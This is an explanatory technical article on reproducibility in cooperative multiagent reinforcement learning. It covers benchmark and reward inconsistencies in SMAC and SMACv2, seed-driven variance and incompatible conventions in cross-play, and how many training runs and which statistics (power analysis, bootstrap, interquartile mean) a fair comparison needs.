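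SMACv2 can be easier than some SMAC maps when rewards are sparse. SMAC's default reward is for damage and kills, but it also offers a sparse reward that depends only on winning or losing. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) tested IPPO with sparse rewards. IPPO won some games on SMACv2 but none on the SMAC maps 3m, 2s3z and 6h_vs_8z, although 3m and 2s3z are easy under the default reward. The paper suggests that SMACv2's random starts push agents to explore more widely. Two papers can therefore report very different results for IPPO on 3m because they used different rewards.

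### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Singh and colleagues found that SMAC was by far the most used benchmark. Recent papers suggest that researchers now use SMACv2 alongside it. *MAGIC* (May 2026) tests on both, along with three particle games. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tests on both, and its method has a clearer lead on SMACv2, where there is still room to improve. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the three smallest SMACv2 scenarios, with five units a side. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports StarCraft results on original SMAC maps such as 2s_vs_1sc and 8m_vs_9m. These examples do not show how common each choice is across the field.

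The new benchmark has also created confusion over map names. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity* runs its experiments on SMACv2 but labels them with the old map names, so its "MMM2" is a randomised version of the map that Gorsane and colleagues studied. The paper explains this in its text, but anyone who copies a score from its tables could easily compare scores from two different games.

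Other groups have built more StarCraft benchmarks. *HLSMAC* (2025) tests high-level strategy and keeps the original evaluation settings of 32 games every 10,000 steps. *StarCraft+* (2025) replaces the scripted enemy with teams that learn, and trains for up to 10 million steps when two algorithms play each other. This removes the risk of overfitting to one script, but a win rate then also depends on the opponent's algorithm and training, and on whether the networks start from random weights or from earlier training against the built-in enemy. *StarCraft+* uses both starting points.

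### The same problem with fixed datasets

In offline multiagent learning, agents train without a simulator, using only a stored dataset of games that other policies played. This could make the method useful where live trial and error is dangerous or expensive. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) examined five papers from leading venues and found much the same problems as in ordinary training, even though fixed data might be expected to make results easier to compare.

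All five papers used SMAC, but they had no map in common. Each reported beating a baseline called MACQL, the multiagent version of conservative Q-learning (CQL), but the name covered different algorithms, and only one paper released the full code. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, so that the agents do not rely on unreliable estimates of them. Formanek and colleagues built two plausible versions of MACQL, one on QMIX and one on MADDPG. The MADDPG version was better on 8m, and the QMIX version was better on 5m_vs_6m.

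Even datasets with the same map name could be incompatible. Two of the papers used 5m_vs_6m data from different modifications of SMAC, so a method trained on one could not run on the other. Of the SMAC datasets in the five papers, 70 were unavailable because of broken links, failed downloads or unreleased data.

To test the progress reported in earlier papers, Formanek and colleagues trained simple baselines on the datasets they could get. For games with discrete actions, they used behaviour cloning, which copies the actions in the data, and independent Q-learning with CQL. For continuous control, they used MADDPG with CQL and an independent method that adds a small amount of behaviour cloning. They ran each baseline ten times with fixed hyperparameters for each benchmark, using the same environment version as each paper, and compared their results with the published scores.

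The best baseline matched or beat the best published method on 35 of 47 datasets (74%). "Matched" means that a t-test found no significant difference, which can happen with five to ten runs even when a real difference exists. Choosing the better of two baselines on each dataset gives the baselines a small advantage, while taking the best published score from several methods favors the published methods. These choices could change the count somewhat, but the baselines often won by a wide margin, so many of the published gains came from weak baselines.

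The result also depended on when training stopped. On a dataset of medium-quality games from the 8m map, QMIX with CQL outperformed behaviour cloning after 25,000 training updates but did worse after 50,000. In ordinary training, a researcher can watch the win rate and stop at the best point. Doing this in offline training requires playing test games in the environment, which offline training is supposed to avoid.

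Which method ranks first can also depend on whether a paper reports final or highest returns. On one dataset from Ant, the simulated walking robot, the behaviour-cloning method finished with an average return of 267, against 103 for MADDPG with CQL, but their highest returns during training were 978 and 1,191 respectively. The runs varied too much for either lead to be reliable.

Formanek and colleagues recommend shared datasets, and some groups have adopted them. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) uses the public OG-MARL collection for five SMAC maps and three SMACv2 scenarios. *O-MAPL* (2025) tests on four SMAC maps, but only two of them are among those five, and it takes its SMACv2 data from another paper.

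## Why runs with different seeds end differently

Even when two groups use the same code, hyperparameters, map and evaluation settings, their runs can end differently because their random seeds differ. On some tasks, changing only the seed can turn a run that wins nearly every game into one that wins almost none.

### What the seed fixes

The seed starts a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever the seed is the same. This sequence determines the initial network weights and usually also the exploratory actions and the stored episodes that go into each training batch. It also determines the random events in the environment if the programmer passes the seed to the simulator. Many programs use several generators, and any that the programmer forgets to seed will behave differently in each run.

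A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the seed does not control the order of the additions. Each partial sum gets rounded, so a different order can change the last digits of the total. Programs that play several games at once add more randomness if they use the games in the order they finish, which depends on how busy the machine is.

Seeds are also not comparable across programs. Two methods that both use seeds 1 to 5 do not get the same random events, because one extra random draw in either program shifts all the later ones.

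*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* isolates these sources of randomness for a single agent learning the Atari game Breakout. The researchers built a deep Q-learning program that gave identical results every time. They then let one source vary at a time and trained five networks in each condition for 20 million steps.

| What varied between runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
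|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Choice of training batches | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| Graphics processor arithmetic | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Random events in the game | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Initial network weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

Five networks give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The difference in spread between the initial weights and the processor arithmetic was significant only at the 10% level. The random events also made the game much harder, so their row is not directly comparable with the others.

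The arithmetic result is the most surprising because those five networks began with the same weights and the same exploratory actions. They trained on nearly the same games for tens of thousands of steps, until a rounding difference changed an action. After that, their games differed and the gaps between the networks widened. The fully deterministic program also produced different learning curves on two machines with different graphics processors and software versions, although each machine reproduced its own curve exactly. Publishing the seeds therefore allows an exact repeat only on matching hardware and software.

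### How a small difference grows when both agents learn

The small game that QMIX cannot represent, in which two agents each choose one of three actions, also shows how a seed can determine the result for agents that learn their own policies. In Hu and colleagues' version, the team earns 12 if both agents choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the partner picks the first action with probability $p$. Choosing the first action then pays, on average,

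$$12p - 12(1-p) = 24p - 12$$

and choosing either of the others pays $-12p$. The first action is better when $24p - 12 > -12p$, which means $p > 1/3$.

| Partner's probability of the first action | Payoff of the first action | Payoff of either other action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −7.20 | −2.40 |
| 0.32 | −4.32 | −3.84 |
| 1/3 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| 0.34 | −3.84 | −4.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −6.00 |

An untrained policy that chooses evenly among three actions is exactly at the threshold, and real networks start close to it. For example, Yu and colleagues scale the initial weights of the last layer of MAPPO's policy by 0.01 on most SMAC maps, which makes the first choices almost even. The seed then makes some actions slightly more likely than others.

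If both agents start with a 0.34 probability of choosing the first action, that action is better by 0.24 points on average, so each agent chooses it slightly more often. This raises its value for the other agent. By the time both probabilities reach 0.5, the advantage has grown to 6 points, and the pair ends up scoring 12. If both start at 0.32, each agent chooses the first action less and less often, and the pair ends up scoring 0. Neither agent can then improve the result alone, because choosing the first action while the partner avoids it loses 12 points.

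The general case follows from the average team payoff. If the agents choose the first action with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the payoff is

$$J = 36\left(x - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(y - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) - 4$$

Each agent's learning signal is proportional to the other agent's tilt. Tilts in the same direction reinforce each other, and when they are in opposite directions, both agents usually end up moving in the direction of the larger one. If the seed is as likely to tilt a policy up as down, about half of all runs will end at 12 and half at 0. Real training also estimates payoffs from sampled games, and the noise in these estimates can push a run across the threshold in its first few updates.

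This dependence disappears if the partner does not learn. Against a partner fixed at 0.34, the first action is the better choice wherever the learner starts, so every seed should lead to the same result. The learner's initial preference matters only because a learning partner responds to it.

The threshold also depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of −0.5 instead of −12, it falls from one third to 1/26, or about 4%. An even starting policy is then far above the threshold, so almost every seed should find the best pair.

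### The spread in the MAPPO results

The SMAC results of Yu and colleagues show how much runs can differ. The table gives the median win rate over six runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The two MAPPO columns differ only in whether the critic's input repeats some information.

| Map | Agents | MAPPO, duplicates removed | MAPPO, duplicates kept | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 88.3 (3.7) | 85.9 (30.9) | 84.4 (33.3) | 9.4 (2.0) |
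| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 84.4 (34.0) | 63.3 (19.2) | 82.8 (19.1) | 82.8 (5.3) |
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6 (2.8) | 87.5 (5.1) | 86.7 (7.3) | 87.5 (2.6) |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 93.8 (2.4) | 85.9 (3.8) | 69.5 (11.8) | 39.1 (9.8) |

On 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO with duplicates kept has a median of 85.9% and a standard deviation of 30.9 points, so at least one run did far worse than the median. Five runs at 86% and one at 10% would give almost exactly these figures, as would four runs at 86% and two at 26%.

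The version without duplicates looks much more reliable on this map, with a standard deviation of 3.7, but six runs are weak evidence. If one run in six fails on average, a set of six will have no failures about a third of the time. A small standard deviation can also mean that every run failed, as with QMIX in the same row.

Some of the spread comes from runs that learn slowly and catch up with more training. On MMM2, longer training raised the median win rate of MAPPO with duplicates kept from 28.1% to 87.5% and cut the standard deviation from 29.6 to 5.1. On 6h_vs_8z, longer training barely changed the standard deviation, from 31.8 to 30.9. The weak runs there had probably settled on a poor strategy, as in the three-action game.

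The tables contain an even more extreme result for *RODE* (2020), a method that gives agents roles, each with a limited set of actions. On the map bane_vs_bane, its median win rate over eight runs is 100%, with a standard deviation of 46.4. The median of eight runs is the average of the fourth and fifth scores, and neither can exceed 100%, so at least five runs must have won every game. The spread must therefore come from the other three. One run at 0% and seven at 100% would give a standard deviation of only 35.4. Two runs at 0% and six at 100% give 46.3, while three at 10% and five at 100% give 46.6. Two or three runs must therefore have won few or no games, on a map where QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO all reached 100% with almost no spread. Judging by these runs, someone who trained RODE once on this map would have had at least a one in four chance of getting a team that almost never won.

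Rare successes can mislead as much as rare failures. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports 25 runs for each of five methods in Overcooked, a game in which agents cook and deliver soup together. The kitchen layout forces the agents to agree on a sequence of steps. The median final return was 0 for every method. One method reached 117 in a single run and stayed at or near zero in the other 24. A study with five runs of that method would have had a one in five chance of including the successful run, and its average would then have been above 23.

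A wide spread does not always mean two separate outcomes, however. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test games that mix cooperation and competition, reports a setting where the results of 30 runs seemed to fall into two clusters. A test for multiple peaks found no evidence of them (p = 0.88), and the researchers withdrew the explanation. With only 30 runs, the test could miss two overlapping clusters, but it would probably detect a clean split between success and failure.

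### Conventions that only one run understands

Runs can also reach the same score with incompatible strategies. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. Nine of the levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together, which is called self-play, settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Agents from different runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they score 0.11 on average. They would do best to choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the others, but agents trained by self-play learn to avoid it because it gives fewer points.

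In Hanabi, a hint can carry any meaning that both players have learned, so separate training runs can settle on different meanings. Hu, Lerer and colleagues found an agent that used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card". When it was paired with an agent from another run, its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

To measure the effect, they trained twelve agents for each of four methods, using four network designs with three seeds each. They tested each agent with its own training partner (self-play) and with agents from the other runs (cross-play). All four methods build on SAD, a form of Q-learning that had the best Hanabi results at the time. The extra task in the table trains the network to predict whether each of the agent's own cards is playable.

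| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods' self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, so a paper that reported only those scores would make the methods look equivalent. The cross-play scores mix the effects of the seed and the network design. One published self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their seed, although the researchers had picked it for its good cross-play.

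Other-Play changes what the agents train for. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play looks for the policy that does best when the partner's labels have been shuffled:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In Hanabi, it permutes the five colours. Each agent gets its own permutation in every game, so one agent's blue may be the other's red. A rule such as "blue means play your first card" therefore stops working, but a rule that treats all colours alike still works. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which helps explain why the cross-play score stayed at 15.32 without the extra task.

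The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages count the points earned before a third failed play, which ended 45% of the games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of those with the self-play agent. The two agents also differed in other parts of their training, so the test does not isolate the effect of Other-Play.

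### Later work on unfamiliar partners

Other-Play needs the programmer to list the game's symmetries in advance, and it does not remove every arbitrary convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, which stops them from reading private meanings into those moves. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. The first level of off-belief learning scored 20.52 and 20.41, about 3.5 points lower with familiar partners but 3 points higher with unfamiliar ones.

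A much simpler change worked as well in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary IPPO with a larger entropy coefficient, then made the trained policies deterministic by always taking the most probable action. They used four runs per setting, or five with five players.

| Players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy: self-play | High entropy: cross-play |
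|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low coefficient was 0.01, and the high one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. With four players and the low coefficient, agents from the same run play almost perfectly together but score almost nothing with agents from other runs.

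Forkel and colleagues also prove that, above some finite entropy coefficient, every starting point leads to the same policy. The proof covers policies stored as a table and trained by following the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. They withdrew an earlier claim about the noisy steps of real training after finding a mistake in its proof, but they still expect the claim to be true.

Runs can agree across seeds and still score badly. In the three-action game, a large enough entropy bonus keeps both agents choosing evenly among the actions, which earns −4 with every seed. In Yokai, a cooperative memory card game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only at entropy coefficients so high that the agents could hardly learn.

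Agreement between seeds is also a limited test of how well agents coordinate with other partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) paired Hanabi agents with bots trained on games between humans. High-entropy IPPO scored 24.43 when agents from different seeds played together, but only 11.64 with these bots. Ordinary IPPO scored 13.60 with the bots, and an off-belief agent scored 19.70.

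Chirra and colleagues then replaced neural network training with coding agents, large language models that can write and run programs. Each agent had up to two hours to write a policy as code, test it in self-play and revise it. The researchers ran each model six times, wording the prompt differently each time. On one Overcooked layout, earlier self-play agents scored 154 when paired with themselves and −55 when paired with agents from other runs (cross-play), while Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 134 in both cases. In the easiest Yokai setting, IPPO's score fell from 7.5 in self-play to 1.6 in cross-play, while the score of GPT-6 Astra's programs fell only from 7.5 to 7.3.

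These runs agree partly because all six runs of a model draw on the same pretrained knowledge of what a sensible partner would do, rather than starting from independent random weights. Programs from different companies' models also worked well together. Memorised solutions probably explain little of this, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked layouts in the benchmark. In Hanabi self-play, the programs scored about 20 to 22 points, less than neural networks, so Chirra and colleagues also trained neural networks with a reward for copying a program's moves. The best of these networks scored 24.28 in self-play, 24.14 across seeds and 21.75 with the bots trained on human games.

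### Competitive self-play

Agents that compete also react to one another's early tilts, but the result is usually a cycle. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the first player's average payoff is

$$4\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

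In matching pennies, the first player wins when the two coins match, and the second wins when they differ. When the second player favors heads, the first learns to favor heads too. The second then learns to favor tails, the first follows, and the two policies circle the equilibrium, where each player chooses heads half the time. The seed sets where on this circle the policies start, so two runs of equal length can end on opposite sides of it.

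In two-player zero-sum games, unlike cooperative games, any equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game against every opponent, so runs that reach different equilibria can play each other without either side getting less than its equilibrium payoff. The seed therefore matters mainly when training has not converged, which is common in large games.

With three or more players, self-play is not generally guaranteed to do well against new opponents. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows that it still does well in games that nearly break down into separate two-player constant-sum games. A tiny version of Hanabi falls far outside this class. Thirty self-play runs on it settled on different conventions, and players from runs with different conventions failed to coordinate.

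### How much of this is specific to several learners

Much of the variation between runs also occurs in deep reinforcement learning with a single agent. In Breakout, which has one agent, differences in the initial weights alone produced a standard deviation of 43.6% of the mean. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three standard algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each and played 100 games with every trained agent. On Space Invaders, the pooled scores of one algorithm's ten agents formed two peaks. On Q*bert, the individual agents trained with another algorithm had two-peaked scores, and the average of about 2,425 was one of the least common results. Results with a single agent can therefore also split into good and bad outcomes, and some of the apparent difference between seeds may come from playing too few evaluation games.

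In the MAPPO results, a map's difficulty explains the spread between seeds better than its number of agents does. The spread is largest on maps where a method sometimes finds the winning strategy and sometimes misses it. The standard deviations above 30 come from maps with six and eight agents. On 27m_vs_30m, where 27 agents learn at once, MAPPO's standard deviation is only 2.4 or 3.8, depending on the critic's input. A single agent can have the same trouble with a hard exploration problem.

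Having several learners adds to the variance between seeds mainly when a game has more than one stable solution. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) supports this with 50 runs per setting on games in which one player sends a signal and another responds. Only one family of games made convergence depend on the seed for every algorithm, and that family has several equilibria in which every type of sender gives the same signal. In its most variable setting, about half of the runs converged. In the other families, the seed almost never affected convergence.

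Runs can also split into incompatible conventions without neural networks. The 30 runs on tiny Hanabi did so using counterfactual regret minimisation, which stores its strategy in a table. Better optimisers or larger networks would therefore not remove the problem.

Ordinary deep learning noise may account for most of the variance on many SMAC maps when researchers use the usual measure, the score of a team that trained together. To settle this, researchers would need to train the same agents with frozen partners and with learning ones, then compare the spread in scores. Failures in cross-play, where agents from different runs are paired, are more clearly a multiagent problem, because a single agent in a fixed environment never has to match a convention from another run.

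## How many runs a comparison needs

When the random seed alone can decide whether a run succeeds, comparing two methods takes enough runs to average out its effect. Most cooperative multiagent papers used few. In the 75 papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed, five was the most common number of runs, both on SMAC (42%) and on the particle games (35%). Twenty-two papers did not state the number, 26 gave no measure of spread, and only one used a statistical test. Before SMAC, researchers working on StarCraft battles made 10 to 20 runs, and the drop may be because SMAC needs more computation.

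Single-agent researchers do much the same. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 18 papers from the machine learning conference ICML 2022 that tested on a common set of simulated robots. Eleven used three to five runs, and three used more than ten.

### A method compared with itself

Suppose methods A and B are the same program. On some map, each run has a 70% chance of finding the winning strategy and winning every game. Otherwise it wins none. With five runs, the probability of exactly $k$ successes is

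$$P(k) = \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k}$$

| Successful runs out of five | Average win rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 40% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 80% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 16.8% |

A and B are copies of the same program, each run five times, and $P(k)$ is the probability that a copy succeeds in exactly $k$ of its runs. A and B get the same average with probability $\sum_k P(k)^2$, which is 27.2%. Their averages differ by one success, or 20 points, with probability $2\sum_k P(k)P(k+1)$, which is 43.3%. In the remaining 29.6% of comparisons, one copy beats the other by 40 points or more. With ten runs each, a 40-point gap requires a difference of four successes, and the probability of a gap at least that large falls to 8.5%.

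The median, which many SMAC papers report, does worse here. The median of five such runs is 0% if at least three fail and 100% otherwise. Two identical methods therefore get medians 100 percentage points apart in 27% of comparisons with five runs each, and in 8% with ten runs each.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard deviation $s$ describes how far single runs spread around their average. The standard error describes how far the average of $N$ runs typically falls from the true mean:

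$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In the example, single runs have a standard deviation of 46 points, so the standard error is 20 points with five runs and 14 with ten. The standard error of the difference between two methods is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Halving either standard error takes four times as many runs. A single run gives no estimate of the spread, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a one-seed result an anecdote.

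Scores can vary widely even when their standard error is small. Clary and colleagues' agents had a pooled mean score of 209.3 on the Atari game Breakout, with a standard error of 3.2, yet scores from individual games covered almost the whole range possible on the first level.

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual version is the average plus or minus $t$ standard errors, where $t$ is 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten. Suppose an algorithm's true success rate is 70%. If four of five runs succeed, the average is 80%, the standard error is 20 points, and the interval runs from 24% to 136%. The upper end exceeds 100% because the formula treats all-or-nothing scores as if they followed a bell curve. If all five runs succeed, which happens 17% of the time, the estimated spread is zero, so the interval shrinks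 to exactly 100% and misses the true mean.

### Statistical power

Researchers can report a difference that does not exist or miss one that does. The usual 5% significance level limits the chance of the first error. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real difference, so a test with 80% power misses it one time in five.

Colas and colleagues showed in 2018 how to choose the number of runs from a target for power. They used Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by its standard error and allows each method its own spread:

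$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N + s_2^2/N}}$$

One way to choose the number of runs $N$ is to do a small pilot study and estimate the standard deviation of each algorithm's results. These estimates are used to compute the chance of missing a gap of a given size for each possible $N$, and the comparison then uses the smallest $N$ for which that chance is tolerable.

Their example compares two versions of DDPG on the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, one with noise added to its actions and one with noise added to its network weights. In a pilot with five runs of each, the action-noise version averaged 3,523 points (standard deviation 1,341) and the weight-noise version averaged 4,905 (standard deviation 990). The gap of 1,382 points was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated a 51% chance of missing a true gap of that size with five runs of each version, and a 19% chance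 with ten. They then made ten runs of each version and found a significant difference (p = 0.0037).

Those percentages apply to a one-sided test, in which the researchers predict beforehand which method will win. The pilot's p-value came from a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. By the same formula, a two-sided test has about a 68% chance of missing the gap with five runs and 31% with ten. Bringing that chance below 20% takes 13 runs.

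The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and scores are roughly bell-shaped, and it treats the standard deviations estimated from the pilot as correct. Estimates from five runs are noisy and too low on average. Colas and colleagues give an example in which 17 runs are needed, but a researcher whose pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40% would plan for seven and miss the difference about 54% of the time instead of the intended 20%. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most papers use for their final results.

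Even a significant difference between two sets of runs doesn't prove that the algorithms differ. In another of their experiments, two sets of five runs of the same DDPG program differed significantly (p = 0.031).

Researchers can skip the pilot by thinking in relative terms, dividing the gap they hope to detect by the standard deviation between runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated thousands of comparisons to measure the power of several tests. For Welch's test on bell-shaped scores they found:

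| Runs per method | Gap of 0.5 standard deviations | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |

For 80% power, they recommend about 100 runs for the smallest gap, 20 for the middle one and 5 to 10 for the largest. With ten runs and equal standard deviation, scores with two peaks gave almost the same power (17%, 54% and 99% for the three gaps). Two-peaked scores are hard to compare mainly because their standard deviation is large.

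If one method succeeds in 90% of its runs and another in 70%, the gap is only about half a standard deviation, though most researchers would call it a substantial improvement. In the simulations, Welch's test detected a gap of that size 69% of the time with 50 runs and 94% with 100. On the hardware that Samvelyan and colleagues used for SMAC, 50 runs of one method on one map would have taken 400 to 800 hours.

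### Why more evaluation games do not replace runs

Playing games with a trained team costs far less than training another one, so researchers might hope to make up for few runs with many evaluation episodes. The two reduce different kinds of noise. If $N$ runs each play $E$ evaluation games, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{game}}^2}{N E}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread of the true win rates between runs, and $\sigma_{\text{game}}$ is the spread of a single game's result due to chance. Playing more games per run shrinks only the second term.

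Suppose the runs' true win rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points. With five runs and 32 games per run, the mean win rate has a standard error of 9.5 points. Playing 3,200 games per run lowers it only to 9.0, but using ten runs with 32 games each lowers it to 6.7.

Playing more games with each trained agent helps when the training runs are similar, as in one of the Atari experiments of Clary and colleagues, where all ten seeds produced similar score distributions. They recommend playing many games with each agent and publishing the whole distribution. That describes the trained agents well, but a claim about a training method also needs many training runs.

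### Pooling runs across maps

Few groups can do 50 runs per map. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed getting more information from three to ten runs by pooling the scores from all the tasks in a benchmark. The scores must first be put on a common scale. Atari researchers, for instance, usually set a random player's score to 0 and an average human's to 1. SMAC win rates already lie between 0 and 1.

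Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs from the results to see how many a comparison needs. Papers on this benchmark usually average the scores from each game's runs and report the median of those averages. They found that this method needs closer to 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

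The interquartile mean (IQM) needs far fewer. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task, it sorts all $MN$ scores, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest:

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{MN} \sum_{k = MN/4 + 1}^{3MN/4} x_{(k)}$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest score. A few extreme scores cannot dominate it, as they can the mean. Half of all scores enter the average, whereas the median depends on the size of at most two game averages.

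Agarwal and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of the IQM with a stratified bootstrap. They draw $N$ runs at random, with replacement, from the $N$ actual runs of each task, compute the IQM of the resampled runs, and repeat this 50,000 times. The 95% interval spans the 2.5th to 97.5th percentiles of the results. Sampling each task separately keeps the tasks equally weighted. Pooling tasks helps because three runs on one task allow only ten different resamples, while three runs on each of 26 tasks allow $10^{26}$.

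Their probability of improvement estimates how often a run of method X beats a run of method Y on a randomly chosen task. On task $m$, the $N$ runs of X and the $K$ runs of Y form $NK$ pairs. If X scores higher in $w_m$ of these pairs and ties in $d_m$, then

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{w_m + d_m/2}{NK}$$

The size of a win does not count, so a method that is one point better in every run gets a probability of 100%.

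A performance profile shows the share of all runs that score above each threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is better at every threshold. On large benchmarks the curves usually cross.

With these tools, Agarwal and colleagues found that many published improvements were uncertain. On Procgen, a set of 16 generated games, several methods had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the method they were reported to improve on, and one had only a 40% to 50% chance.

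### What pooling hides

The IQM's resistance to extreme scores is a weakness when those scores come from failed training runs. The table compares two hypothetical methods with 12 runs each. Method A fails in a third of its runs, and Method B is reliable but never excellent.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates | Eight runs at 90%, four at 0% | All runs at 75% |
| Mean | 60% | 75% |
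| Median | 90% | 75% |
| Interquartile mean | 75% | 75% |
| Mean of the worst quarter of runs | 0% | 75% |
| Probability of beating the other | 67% | 33% |
| Share of runs above 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Share of runs above 80% | 67% | 0% |

The IQM discards three of A's four failures and is the same for both methods, while the probability of improvement favours A. When scores are pooled over maps, the IQM can exclude every failure. If A failed in a third of its runs on only 4 of 14 maps, the failures would make up less than a tenth of all scores and would normally all fall in the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards.

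The failures do show up in the performance profile, and in the mean of the worst quarter of runs, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest as a measure of progress on the hardest tasks. But the profile does not show which maps the failures occur on. A method that fails in a third of its runs on every map has the same curve as one that fails in every run on a third of the maps. The difference matters to users, who can train the first method again after a failure, while retraining the second won't help on the maps where it always fails. Researchers therefore need to publish the scores for each map.

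Training three teams with A and keeping the best fails only one time in 27. But Agarwal and colleagues argue that the best of several runs is the result of a different algorithm. Anyone who proposes this algorithm should repeat the whole procedure several times, and a fair comparison would also give B three times the training.

### Objections and replies

The most common technical objection is to using the bootstrap with few runs, because they represent the possible outcomes badly. Colas and colleagues advised in 2018 against using it with fewer than 20 runs, and in 2019 raised that minimum to 50. In the 2018 study, they repeatedly split runs of a single algorithm into two groups. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a false difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In the all-or-nothing example above, a 95% bootstrap interval from five runs on one map contains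 the true mean only 80% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that pooling runs across many tasks makes the problem much smaller. They checked this against 200 runs per game of one algorithm. Intervals for a single game often captured the true mean less than 95% of the time even with 30 runs, while pooled intervals over 26 games were accurate with about ten. With three runs, even the pooled intervals were too narrow. For a mean, this happens because resampling $N$ runs gives, on average, only $(N-1)/N$ of the true variance, however many tasks there are. The interval is therefore about 18% too narrow with three runs, 11% with five and 5% with ten. SMAC papers that use four to six maps also gain less from pooling than a study of 26 games.

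*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) nevertheless recommends the bootstrap by default. It recommends the t-distribution, which gives tighter intervals from the same data, only if a check shows that the scores suit it. The paper's example uses 30 runs, so the disagreement with Colas and colleagues matters mainly for the small numbers of runs that multiagent papers use.

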